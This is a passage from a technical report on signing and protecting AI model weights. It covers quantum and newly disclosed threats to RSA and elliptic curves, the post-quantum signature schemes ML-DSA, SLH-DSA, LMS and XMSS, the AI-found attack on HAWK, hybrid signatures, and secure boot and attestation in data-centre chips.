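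Expert opinion varies widely. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks specialists how likely it is that a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 in a day. The specialists answer in ranges, and their average estimate of the chance of such a machine within ten years rose from between 19 and 34 per cent in the 2024 survey to between 28 and 49 per cent in the 2025 survey. Both surveys predate the estimates from 2026. Justin Drake, who co-wrote the Google study, has since put the chance that a quantum computer will derive a Bitcoin-type key by 2032 at 10 per cent or more. The mathematician Gil Kalai, by contrast, has long argued that noise will prevent useful quantum computers altogether.

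According to these forecasts, the signature algorithms in use now have a good chance of staying secure for another ten years and a substantial chance of being broken sooner. That may be enough for keys in software that updates every month, but not for keys in a device that will be in use until 2045.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

Everything so far concerns published attacks. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about unpublished ones. In "recent months", while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made several further points:

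- The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.
- They have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.
- The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.
- The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

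The companies did not name the algorithms. They also did not say whether the weaknesses affect signatures, what resources an attack would take, whether it would need a quantum computer, or whether longer keys would help.

Officials in the United States and Britain had already commented that week. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director made a joint statement (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and the NSA issued a separate notice to operators of classified and military systems (NSA, 2026). In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke to journalists (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), and the prime minister's office also gave its view (The News International,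 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

| Who | Date | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NSA alone | 2 December | "A significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, when taken together with quantum computing |
| NCSC | 3 December | "No immediate threat"; a matter of national security, not something criminals are likely to exploit |
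| UK prime minister's office | 3 December | Possibly a serious risk to encryption, but neither imminent nor pervasive |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |

These statements are compatible, but some are less reassuring than others. Read literally, the American joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so a government with a large computing budget might still be able to attack a few valuable keys. Whitehouse denied any immediate threat, but his remark about national security suggests that states are the attackers to worry about. That offers AI developers little reassurance, since the makers of Stuxnet and Flame, probably states, are the kind of attacker who would want to forge a signature on an update.

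Whitehouse gave the clearest outside confirmation, calling the discovery new and valid. He said it concerned algorithms currently in use, but declined to name them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Ferry (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, thinks an attack would probably not need a quantum computer, but presents this as the current understanding among outsiders.

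None of the official statements confirms the New York Times report about elliptic curves. The NSA told operators to remove several algorithms, including some widely used to sign software. This instruction does not show which algorithms are weak, because the NSA had never approved the ones it listed for national security systems, and it did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

Soghoian (2026) criticises this secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He argues that people panic when they lack solid information, which makes major upgrades expensive, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak. He would also rather hear from NIST, which sets civilian standards, than from the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes. The case for secrecy is that an attacker could learn where to look from even the name of an algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves wrote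 that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so secrecy may help only for a limited time.

If the most capable researchers stop work or stop publishing, a year without a published attack on RSA or elliptic curves will be weaker evidence of their strength than it used to be. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, cites reports that Google largely stopped its cryptography research in November, that Anthropic's has been in a "holding pattern" since October, and that OpenAI halted some work at the NSA's request. The NSA is also reportedly considering requiring researchers to submit significant AI-assisted findings to it first.

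### What follows for signatures

If the weaknesses let an attacker derive signing keys, the consequences are the same as for any other derived key, and their extent depends mainly on how much each key costs to derive. Suppose, for example, that each key took a million dollars and a month of computing. Nobody would spend that on the key of a small publisher with a few hundred users. The key of a certificate authority or a transparency log would be worth far more to an attacker, because it could help forge signatures for many publishers. At a thousand dollars per key, small publishers would be in danger too.

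The defenders' options would depend on how the attack scales. RSA is only an arithmetic example here. If an attack made every RSA key four million times easier to break, a 3,072-bit key would be about as strong as people now believe a 2,048-bit key is, and longer keys would give developers more time. If the work grew only slowly with key length, as it does with Shor's algorithm, longer keys would barely help and developers would have to change algorithms. The NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change algorithms. That doesn't show how the undisclosed attack scales, because the agency may be thinking of conventional factoring.

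The weaknesses might instead affect only encryption, or only the way two computers agree on a secret key. A model's signature would then be as reliable as before, and it would matter more, because an attacker who could alter a download in transit still couldn't make the altered file match the signature. But the attacker might read passwords or login tokens in the decrypted traffic. With a laboratory's login token, the attacker could get a valid certificate from Sigstore and sign a false model without breaking any signature algorithm. A signing key kept in a hardware token would be safe from this attack.

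RSA and elliptic curves are each used for both encryption and signatures, so solving the mathematical problem behind either one would endanger both of its uses. The companies' reference to "the underlying mathematics" rules out a programming error, but it doesn't show which uses are at risk.

Nearly everyone depends on either RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms. Ferry's employer, GitGuardian, which searches for exposed passwords and keys, found that 55 per cent of the private keys it observed in November 2026 were RSA, 45 per cent were elliptic-curve and fewer than 1 per cent were post-quantum. This isn't a random sample of all keys, and it mixes signing with other uses, but it suggests that few organisations have an alternative ready. Even if the December discoveries don't affect signatures, those organisations will still have to replace both because of quantum computers.

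### The outlook for hash functions

Hash functions are much less vulnerable to known quantum attacks. Shor's algorithm relies on a regular mathematical structure in factoring and discrete logarithms that SHA-256 is not known to have. Grover's search, the best general quantum attack, would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a second preimage for SHA-256.

Finding an input that matches a given 256-bit hash is not yet feasible, even with a quantum computer. A quantum computer that could test a billion hashes per second, far faster than any current design, would need about 10²² years. A million of them would finish only a thousand times sooner. A quantum method could find collisions in about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of the conventional 2¹²⁸, but it needs a quantum memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries, which nobody knows how to build.

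Mathematical advances could weaken SHA-256, as they did MD5 and SHA-1. The December statements give some indirect reassurance. The two companies said their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and one of those standards, SLH-DSA, can be built on SHA-256. A serious weakness in SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with that claim. The reassurance is weaker for collisions, because SLH-DSA depends less on collision resistance than ordinary signatures do.

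In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. AES is the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. The attack does not break the full cipher, and it is wholly impractical even against seven rounds because it assumes that the victim encrypts about 4 × 10³¹ messages of the attacker's choice. It does not weaken the signature schemes described here, since they don't rely on AES. The result also can't simply be transferred to SHA-256, which has a different design.

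The same work produced gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1, whose collisions were already public. Anthropic did not mention SHA-256, but that doesn't mean the model tried to attack it and failed. The project shows that such attempts have become cheap. The model found the AES attack in about a week, using roughly $100,000 of computing. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

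The NSA is keeping hash functions from the SHA-256 family for the quantum era. Stern (2026) lists SHA-384 and SHA-512, which have longer outputs than SHA-256, for general use in classified systems. For signing firmware, it recommends a form of LMS that uses SHA-256 truncated to 192 bits. In March, Stern expected no major changes to the list during the transition. On 2 December, after the AES result and the companies' private disclosures, the NSA was still directing operators to the same algorithms.

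## Replacement signature algorithms and how far they can be trusted

NIST has approved four post-quantum signature schemes. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. NIST published the final standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in August 2024. It had approved LMS and XMSS earlier, according to a Federal Register notice (2024).

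Few systems use the new signatures so far, though some have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that ML-KEM, the lattice standard for agreeing on encryption keys, is much more common. That change was more urgent because messages recorded now could be decrypted later.

### How ML-DSA works

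Equations such as 3*x* + 2*y* = 12 and *x* + 5*y* = 17 are easy to solve by combining them until one unknown remains. If the right-hand side of each equation contains a small, unknown error, combining the equations also combines the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors soon hide the answer. Cryptographers call the problem of solving equations with these errors Learning With Errors. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* bases ML-DSA on a version of it, and on the related problem of finding small solutions to a large system of equations.

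The private key consists of two lists of small numbers, *s₁* and *s₂*. The public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and the list *t* = *As₁* + *s₂*, where *s₂* plays the part of the errors. Leaving out some compression, the laboratory signs like this:

1. It picks a fresh secret list *y* of fairly small numbers and computes *w* = *Ay*.
2. It rounds *w* and hashes the result together with the message. The hash determines a challenge, *c*.
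3. It computes *z* = *y* + *cs₁*. If any number in *z* falls outside a set range, *z* could reveal something about the private key, so the laboratory discards it and starts again. This takes four or five attempts on average.
4. It publishes *z*, the hash and a few correction bits as the signature.

The hospital's verifier computes *Az* − *ct*, which equals *w* − *cs₂*. Since *cs₂* is small, rounding with the help of the correction bits gives the same result as in step 2, so the verifier can recompute the hash and compare. It also checks that the numbers in *z* are small, because otherwise anyone could find a suitable *z* by ordinary algebra.

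The signer must keep *y* secret and never reuse it, just as Sony should have done with its secret numbers for ECDSA. By default, the signer derives *y* from fresh randomness and a stored secret, so a faulty random number generator alone does not expose the key.

A table of unrelated numbers would make the keys very large. ML-DSA therefore builds *A* from blocks with a regular algebraic pattern and generates the whole table from a 32-byte seed. Lattices with such a pattern are called structured. The pattern makes signatures smaller and faster, but attackers may be able to exploit it.

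The standard offers three parameter sets, ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87, which NIST places in security categories 2, 3 and 5 respectively. Category 5, the highest, means an attack should take at least as much computation as searching for a 256-bit AES key.

### One-time keys and the danger of reusing them

Hash-based signatures grew out of an idea from the 1970s. To sign one bit, the signer first picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. Later the signer reveals the secret that matches the bit. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash, but nobody else can produce the other secret without reversing the hash function. With 256 such pairs, a laboratory can sign the 256-bit hash of a file.

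Such a key can safely sign only once. Two signatures on different files would reveal both secrets at about half of the 256 positions, giving a forger much of what they need to sign another file.

LMS and XMSS use a more compact kind of one-time key and arrange many of them in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses for its entries. The root of the tree is the public key. A tree with 1,024 one-time keys can sign 1,024 releases, and each signature includes the ten hashes that connect its one-time key to the root.

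The signer has to keep a record, called the state, of which one-time keys it has used. Suppose the laboratory's server has used keys 1 to 500 when its disk fails, and the staff restore a backup made just after key 480 was used. The next 20 releases will reuse keys 481 to 500. Two servers that share a private key, or a copied virtual machine, can cause the same problem. Every signature will still verify, so the mistake may go unnoticed, but an outsider who compares the published signatures might be able to forge new ones.

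NIST requires LMS and XMSS signing to take place inside hardware that never exports the private key. This prevents careless copying but also rules out ordinary backups, so a laboratory needs a second key that its users' verifiers already accept in case the hardware fails. These conditions suit a manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a year better than an automated system that signs thousands of files on many servers.

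SLH-DSA does not require the signer to keep state. According to NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard*, one key pair contains at least 2⁶³ smaller keys, all generated from a single seed. A randomised hash of the message selects which key signs it. Each key can safely sign a few messages, so it does no harm if two messages occasionally select the same one. A single tree holding that many keys would be infeasible to compute, so the standard stacks 7 to 22 layers of smaller trees, and keys in each layer sign the roots of the trees in the layer below. Each SLH-DSA signature includes a signature from every layer, which makes it long.

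SLH-DSA also tolerates some weaknesses in its hash function. NIST believes that even practical collisions in the functions it uses internally would not let anyone forge signatures. That protection is lost if the signer hashes a file first and then signs the hash, as model signing does. The OMS statement lists SHA-256 hashes of the files, so a collision attack on SHA-256 would still work. For the highest security category, NIST requires hashes of at least 64 bytes, twice the length of SHA-256's. The flaw is not urgent because SHA-256 collisions are still far from practical, but moving to the largest version of SLH-DSA would not strengthen the file hashes.

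### A smaller version for fewer signatures

An SLH-DSA key can make up to 2⁶⁴ signatures, enough for over 58 years at ten billion a second. No laboratory needs that many, and a lower limit allows shorter signatures. In April 2026, NIST published a draft, SP 800-230, that adds versions with lower limits, and it took comments until 12 June.

In 2025, NIST planned to standardise three versions limited to 2²⁴ signatures, about 16.8 million, for certificates, software and firmware. It decided against a limit of 2¹⁶, partly because exceeding such a low limit by mistake would carry a greater risk. In its request for comments on the draft, NIST told users to make sure a key never exceeds its limit.

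A laboratory that signed 100 releases a day would need about 460 years to make 2²⁴ signatures. An online certificate authority that signed ten certificates a second would reach that limit in less than three weeks. The new versions therefore suit release keys and trust anchors much better than services such as Sigstore's. Exceeding their limit makes forgery gradually easier, whereas reusing an LMS one-time key can expose it at once.

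### FN-DSA

NIST is also preparing FN-DSA, a lattice signature scheme derived from Falcon. In the submitted version of Falcon, the smallest public key is 897 bytes and the smallest signature about 666 bytes, much smaller than ML-DSA's. But signing uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and small rounding errors can cause faults. The ML-DSA standard forbids floating-point arithmetic for this reason.

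*Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still described FN-DSA as a future standard in August. NIST's web page *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), last updated on 5 August 2026, lists neither a draft nor a final version of it. A developer who needs an approved algorithm now can't choose FN-DSA.

### Size and speed

The table compares the new algorithms with ECDSA and RSA. The sizes for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA come from the final standards, and those for LMS and XMSS assume SHA-256 and a tree of 1,024 one-time keys.

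| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | Fast | Fast |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | Medium | Very fast |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Medium | Fast |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Medium | Fast |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Medium | Fast |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Slow | Medium |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Slow | Medium |
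| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | Slow | Medium |
| LMS | 56 | 1,452 | Medium | Medium |
| XMSS | 68 | 2,500 | Medium | Medium |

The speed ratings for two of the algorithms come from the company Project Eleven's registry entries, *ML-DSA* and *SLH-DSA*, which give no measured times. The other ratings are rough placements on the same scale. The letter "s" marks versions of SLH-DSA with small signatures, and "f" marks versions with fast signing.

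SLH-DSA is relatively slow, but the time it takes to sign or check a signature is negligible for a laboratory that needs half an hour to hash its largest model. NIST notes that one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 2.2 million hash calculations, which would take about a fifth of a second on a processor that does ten million a second. Checking the signature takes only about 2,000 calculations, judging by the numbers in the standard.

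Signature size also matters little for model weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The largest SLH-DSA signature is about 50 kilobytes, roughly 2.8 million times smaller. Even a chain of three such signatures, from the trust anchor to the weights, would add only about 150 kilobytes. AI developers can therefore sign weights with the most conservative algorithm available without noticeable overhead.

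Size matters more where signatures are numerous or space is short:

- **Certificates.** A web server sends its certificate chain again and again. A chain with three signatures and two public keys takes 320 bytes with ECDSA, about 9,900 with ML-DSA-44 and about 23,600 with SLH-DSA-128s.
- **Transparency logs.** The signatures in a log with a billion entries take up 64 gigabytes with ECDSA, 2.4 terabytes with ML-DSA-44 and 50 terabytes with SLH-DSA-256f.
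- **Tokens.** A program may send its credentials with every request. Many web servers limit a request header to about 8 kilobytes, and even the smallest SLH-DSA signature exceeds that once the program has encoded it as text.
- **Small chips.** A 50-kilobyte signature might nearly fill the working memory of a cheap controller. On the other hand, SLH-DSA's 32-byte or 64-byte public key is easier to store permanently in a chip than ML-DSA's.

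### The fall of HAWK

Confidence in a signature algorithm, like confidence that factoring is hard, comes from capable people having tried and failed to find an efficient attack. Standardisation doesn't prove that the algorithm is secure. In 2026, AI systems began looking for attacks too.

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme in a later NIST competition, which began with a call for new designs in 2022. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and HAWK was out of the competition within a day.

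The attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a private key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its claimed strength, which would have removed much of the reason for choosing it.

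Claude worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published code that demonstrates the attack, so others could test the result.

The attack on HAWK does not carry over to ML-DSA, which relies on a different problem. It came before any product used HAWK, as the competition intended, but it shows that two years of expert review can miss a serious weakness. An attack that took an hour on a laptop had already broken an earlier candidate, the encryption scheme SIKE.

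ML-DSA has had more scrutiny because its designers submitted the original version, Dilithium, in 2017. Bernstein's *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (June 2026) warns against overstating this. The 2024 standard is the sixth incompatible version of Dilithium, and the designers made some of the changes because attacks on lattices had improved. Bernstein also cites papers from October 2025 and February 2026 that further lowered the estimated strength of ML-DSA and similar systems. He isn't neutral, since he helped design two of ML-DSA's rivals, Ed25519 and the scheme behind SLH-DSA, but the history of changes is public.

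### The November result on lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published more general research on lattice cryptography, which is separate from the undisclosed weaknesses. Its main paper describes a faster quantum method for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses.

According to Ryan, Anthropic states in its paper that the method is impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their standard sizes. Anthropic did not present the result as a break. The company also found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, whose numbers follow no special pattern. Some of its other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

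The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the research two weeks before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG agrees that the method does not threaten the current standards. The method would take vastly more computing than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Against ML-DSA-44, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. By comparison, Google's design for attacking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs fewer than 2²⁷ of its most demanding operations.

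The result matters because of how the cost grows. Cryptographers had expected the work of a quantum attack to grow exponentially with the size of the lattice problem. Anthropic's method grows "quasi-polynomially", which is much slower. Two simple formulas show the difference, though neither gives the cost of a real attack:

| Size (*n*) | Exponential: 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial: *n* to the power log₂ *n* |
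|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

Doubling the size squares the work under the first formula but adds comparatively little under the second. A method of the second kind can still be useless in practice if it takes an enormous amount of work to begin with, as this one does.

ML-DSA also keeps the size *n* of each structured block at 256 in all three versions, whereas the result assumes that *n* grows. The stronger versions use more blocks. The new method needs more computation as the number of blocks rises, so these versions still offer more protection. CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. For model weights, moving from ML-DSA-44 to ML-DSA-87 adds about 2 kilobytes to the signature.

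CIRG expects other researchers to improve the method soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and CIRG describes them as only slightly faster than exponential time. Two such results within weeks are a reason not to rely on structured lattices alone.

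On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, but it gave no calculations. It urged organisations to speed up their planned transition, starting with critical systems. Soghoian points out that the statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice research, not the secret findings.

Ryan and CIRG give users slightly different advice. Ryan, writing two days before NIST's statement, told organisations that already use ML-DSA to change nothing, because a hurried replacement could introduce mistakes, and told those still planning to adopt it to watch for guidance. CIRG recommends continuing the transition, since waiting would prolong the use of systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG's argument is stronger for long-lived keys, because a laboratory that postponed ML-DSA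 over this result would keep using ECDSA, whose quantum weakness is far more serious.

None of the published findings affects SLH-DSA, LMS or XMSS, which don't use lattices.

### Bugs in the new software

A sound signature algorithm is of little use if its implementation has a serious flaw. Project Eleven rates the risk to ML-DSA's mathematical assumptions as low and the risk from its implementation as high.

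Bernstein lists four vulnerabilities announced in Dilithium and ML-DSA software by June 2026. Both official versions of Dilithium from 2017 had the same serious fault in how they generated secret numbers. The other two vulnerabilities were in libcrux, a library advertised by its makers as formally verified, meaning checked by mathematical proof. Bernstein doesn't count those two as severe because they did not let an attacker sign new messages. He also mentions a bug that occasionally made another ML-DSA library produce signatures that didn't conform to the standard.

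Faults in secret numbers are hard to spot because the faulty software can still produce signatures that other programs accept. Bernstein recommends tests that hold the random input fixed and compare the exact output with a known answer. Many libraries don't run such tests thoroughly.

He also estimates how many signing keys will be exposed to severe bugs:

1. He expects about 50 libraries to implement ML-DSA, with 100,000 to 200,000 lines of new code between them.
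2. Two older cryptographic libraries had 0.45 and 1.19 reported vulnerabilities per thousand new lines. At those rates, the ML-DSA code would contain between 45 and 237. Bernstein settles on 100, or two per library.
3. In the older data, about one in eight cryptographic vulnerabilities was severe. A new ML-DSA library would therefore have roughly a one in four chance of containing a severe one.
4. He assumes that developers fix a fifth of the remaining faults each year.

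He makes a similar estimate for Ed25519, whose software has had over a decade of use, and for the two signatures together:

| What the signer uses | Keys exposed to a severe bug in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Ed25519 alone | 1.6% |
| ML-DSA alone | 18% |
| Both, with both checks required | 4.1% |

These figures are speculative. The data on older libraries cover 2010 to 2020, before AI systems reviewed or wrote much code, and Bernstein leaves AI out because he can't tell whether its reviewing or its writing of code will have the larger effect. He found eight entries for Dilithium or ML-DSA in the public register of vulnerabilities and classed none as severe, though most of the software is too new for this to mean much. The comparison between ML-DSA alone and both signatures is more robust than the individual percentages, because a second check helps as long as the two programs don't usually fail together.

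### The case for two signatures

A hybrid signature still protects a model if one of its two algorithms fails, because an attacker has to forge both signatures. Bernstein concludes that nobody should use ML-DSA alone. CIRG also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography library, takes the opposite view. As Bernstein quotes him, he wants developers to move straight to ML-DSA-44 because hybrid signatures would slow them down. He thinks the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid signature helps only if somebody breaks ML-DSA on an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrive. He also considers ML-DSA easier to implement safely than the older algorithms.

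Bernstein replies that nearly all the new code in a hybrid is the ML-DSA code that developers would have to write anyway. He adds that the elliptic-curve half would still be useful after the first quantum computer able to break it is built, because few attackers would own one and each key would take time to break. This second argument is weak for the most valuable keys. In Bernstein's model, a billion-dollar quantum computer in 2029 breaks about 33,000 of the roughly one billion Ed25519 keys in use. But the attacker would start with trust anchors and the keys that sign popular software, so a major AI laboratory's release key could well be among the first broken.

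Others argue that signatures need a second algorithm less than encryption does. Nadim Kobeissi, who found the two libcrux vulnerabilities, notes that a future attacker can decrypt a recorded message but can't change a past decision based on a signature. Bernstein answers that this is a reason to add a post-quantum algorithm to encryption quickly, but doesn't show that it is safe to drop the old algorithm from signatures after adding the new one.

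Google's Sophie Schmieg argues that the damage from a broken signing key ends when its owner revokes it. Bernstein's counterexample is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that attackers broke into in 2011. The attackers intercepted the connections of hundreds of thousands of people before browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked fewer than a fifth of the certificates known to have signed malware, which makes revocation look weaker still.

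The objection about complexity is stronger, and Bernstein's own figures support it. Most of the 4.1 per cent comes from bugs that let an attacker take control of the whole program and skip the second check. He assumes that one severe bug in five does this. At that rate, adding ML-DSA to Ed25519 exposes more keys to bugs in 2027 than keeping Ed25519 alone, but at one in 20 it exposes fewer. Bernstein therefore doesn't recommend either option in general. He would prefer the hybrid if the ML-DSA code ran in isolation, so that a fault in it could not disable the other check.

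Hybrids also create operational problems. The laboratory has to guard two private keys, patch two libraries and agree on a file format. If either signature fails to verify because of a bug, the hospital has to reject a genuine model. If the hospital responds by accepting either signature on its own, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one, which makes the hybrid less secure than the stronger signature alone.

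Bernstein also wrote before the December reports of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. If an attacker can easily break an elliptic-curve key, pairing it with ML-DSA adds little protection against a fault in ML-DSA. For model weights, SLH-DSA is a better match for ML-DSA. An ML-DSA-87 signature and the largest SLH-DSA signature together take up about 54 kilobytes, and a new attack on lattices would leave the hash-based SLH-DSA signature intact. Both implementations would be fairly new and lack the long record of Ed25519 software, so developers would need to test them carefully. For tokens and small chips that have no room for SLH-DSA, the practical choice is still ML-DSA, with or without an elliptic-curve signature.

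## Hardware roots of trust and attestation

A server can check the signature on a model, but an attacker who controls the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts its chips, can make that check accept any model. Firmware is therefore signed too, and a verifier built into a chip checks the first signature. Even a post-quantum signature on the weights gives little protection if the server accepts forged firmware.

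### How secure boot works

Secure boot is a chain of checks that runs each time a device starts. It begins at the root of trust, the part of a chip that all the other software relies on and that nothing else checks. Suppose the hospital buys a server with an AI accelerator:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns the hash of its public key into fuses, which are tiny memory cells that it can set but never clear.
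2. When the hospital switches the server on, the chip runs a short program from read-only memory (ROM). Nobody can change this program after the factory has made the chip.
3. The ROM program loads the first piece of firmware, which comes with a signature and the manufacturer's public key. The program hashes the key, compares the result with the fuses, and then uses the key to check the signature.
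4. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system.
5. The operating system starts the program that loads the model, which can then check the signature on the weights.

*Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance specification for an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, describes step 3 in more detail. The firmware comes with a list of hashes of the manufacturer's keys, and the fuses hold a hash of that list. The ROM program checks the list against that hash, then confirms that the key in use is on the list and has not been revoked. It then checks the manufacturer's signature and a separate one from the device's owner, such as a cloud company. Finally, it compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses and rejects the firmware if the number is too low, even if the signatures are valid. This prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old release with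 a known fault.

An attacker who has derived the manufacturer's key can sign his own firmware and give it a high version number. The owner's signature won't stop him if it relies on the same broken algorithm. He still has to get the firmware onto the machine, for instance through the update system, but once it runs he controls every later check.

### How attestation works

Secure boot can keep bad firmware off a machine, but it doesn't tell anyone elsewhere what the machine is running. A laboratory needs to know this before it sends private weights to somebody else's server. Hardware attestation gives it evidence:

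1. As each piece of firmware loads, the chip hashes it and records the hash. Engineers call this a measurement.
2. The laboratory sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the random number with its attestation key.
4. The laboratory's verifier checks the signature and the certificates that link the attestation key to the manufacturer's trust anchor. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an earlier one.
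5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, the laboratory sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Caliptra gives each layer of firmware its own key. The chip starts with a secret *s₀* that no other chip has, and computes a new secret for each layer. Slightly simplified, the rule is

*sₙ₊₁* = HMAC(*sₙ*, *H*(*codeₙ₊₁*)),

where HMAC is a way of hashing data together with a secret. The chip derives a key pair from each secret, and each layer's key signs a certificate for the next. If somebody alters the firmware, its hash changes, so it gets a different key and a certificate that shows the new hash.

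A quantum computer would not seriously weaken the hashing in this design, but it could let an attacker derive a private key from a public key in one of the certificates. The attacker could then make an ordinary computer pass for a protected server without the chip's secret, and the laboratory would send them the key to its weights. Revoking the broken key afterward would not get the weights back, so a forged attestation can do the same lasting damage as broken encryption.

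### Algorithms in current AI hardware

Attestation is central to confidential computing, in which a chip keeps a customer's program and data in a protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. AMD offers this as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. NVIDIA extended it to graphics processors with its Hopper generation (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

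AMD documents its keys most fully. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), an RSA root key certifies an intermediate RSA key. Both keys are 4,096 bits long, and their certificates are valid for 25 years. The intermediate key certifies a P-384 ECDSA key for each processor, with a certificate valid for seven years. Nearly every product line has its own root key, though the Siena processors share theirs with the Genoa line. An attacker who derived one of these private root keys could certify false chip keys for the whole product line.

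Intel's TDX documentation lists a P-256 ECDSA signature in the attestation report, and Intel supports ECDSA attestation on all its TDX products. According to the security company enclaive, SGX, an older Intel system, uses a chain in which Intel's root certifies a P-256 key for each chip, and that key certifies the one that signs reports. P-256 is also Sigstore's default curve, so the same mathematical break could compromise both a model's signature and the attestation of the Intel server that runs it.

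NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2025) specifies SHA-384 and ECDSA on P-384 for attestation on some of the company's networking chips. It covers hardware that connects GPUs into clusters, including recent ConnectX and BlueField network cards and the NVLink 6 switch, but not the GPUs themselves. The GPUs probably use the same curve, but that is an inference from the networking chips. No public document seems to name the signing algorithms in Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

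| Hardware | Key that signs the attestation report | Keys above it | Known quantum weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA P-384 | RSA-4096 | Yes |
| Intel TDX | ECDSA P-256 | ECDSA P-256 for the chip's key, going by SGX | Yes |
| NVIDIA networking chips | ECDSA P-384 | NVIDIA's certificate authority | Yes |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Probably ECDSA P-384 | Not confirmed | Probably |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium | Not documented | Not documented | Unknown |

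Less is public about firmware signatures, but Intel has started to replace its own. Since 2023, some Intel platforms, including the Xeon 6 server chips, have had quantum-resistant checks of microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. According to Quantum Computing Report, Intel has built XMSS and LMS firmware signing into five generations of chips. A recent Intel server may therefore reject forged microcode but still produce attestation reports that a quantum attacker could forge.

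Many customers use an online service to check reports, which adds another signature. Intel's service can check a TDX machine together with its NVIDIA GPU. It forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, whose service returns a signed token with the result. An attacker who derived the key that signs the token could forge the result without breaking any key in a chip. But these services are ordinary software, so Intel and NVIDIA could change the services' signing algorithms much sooner than the chips.

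### What can change after manufacture

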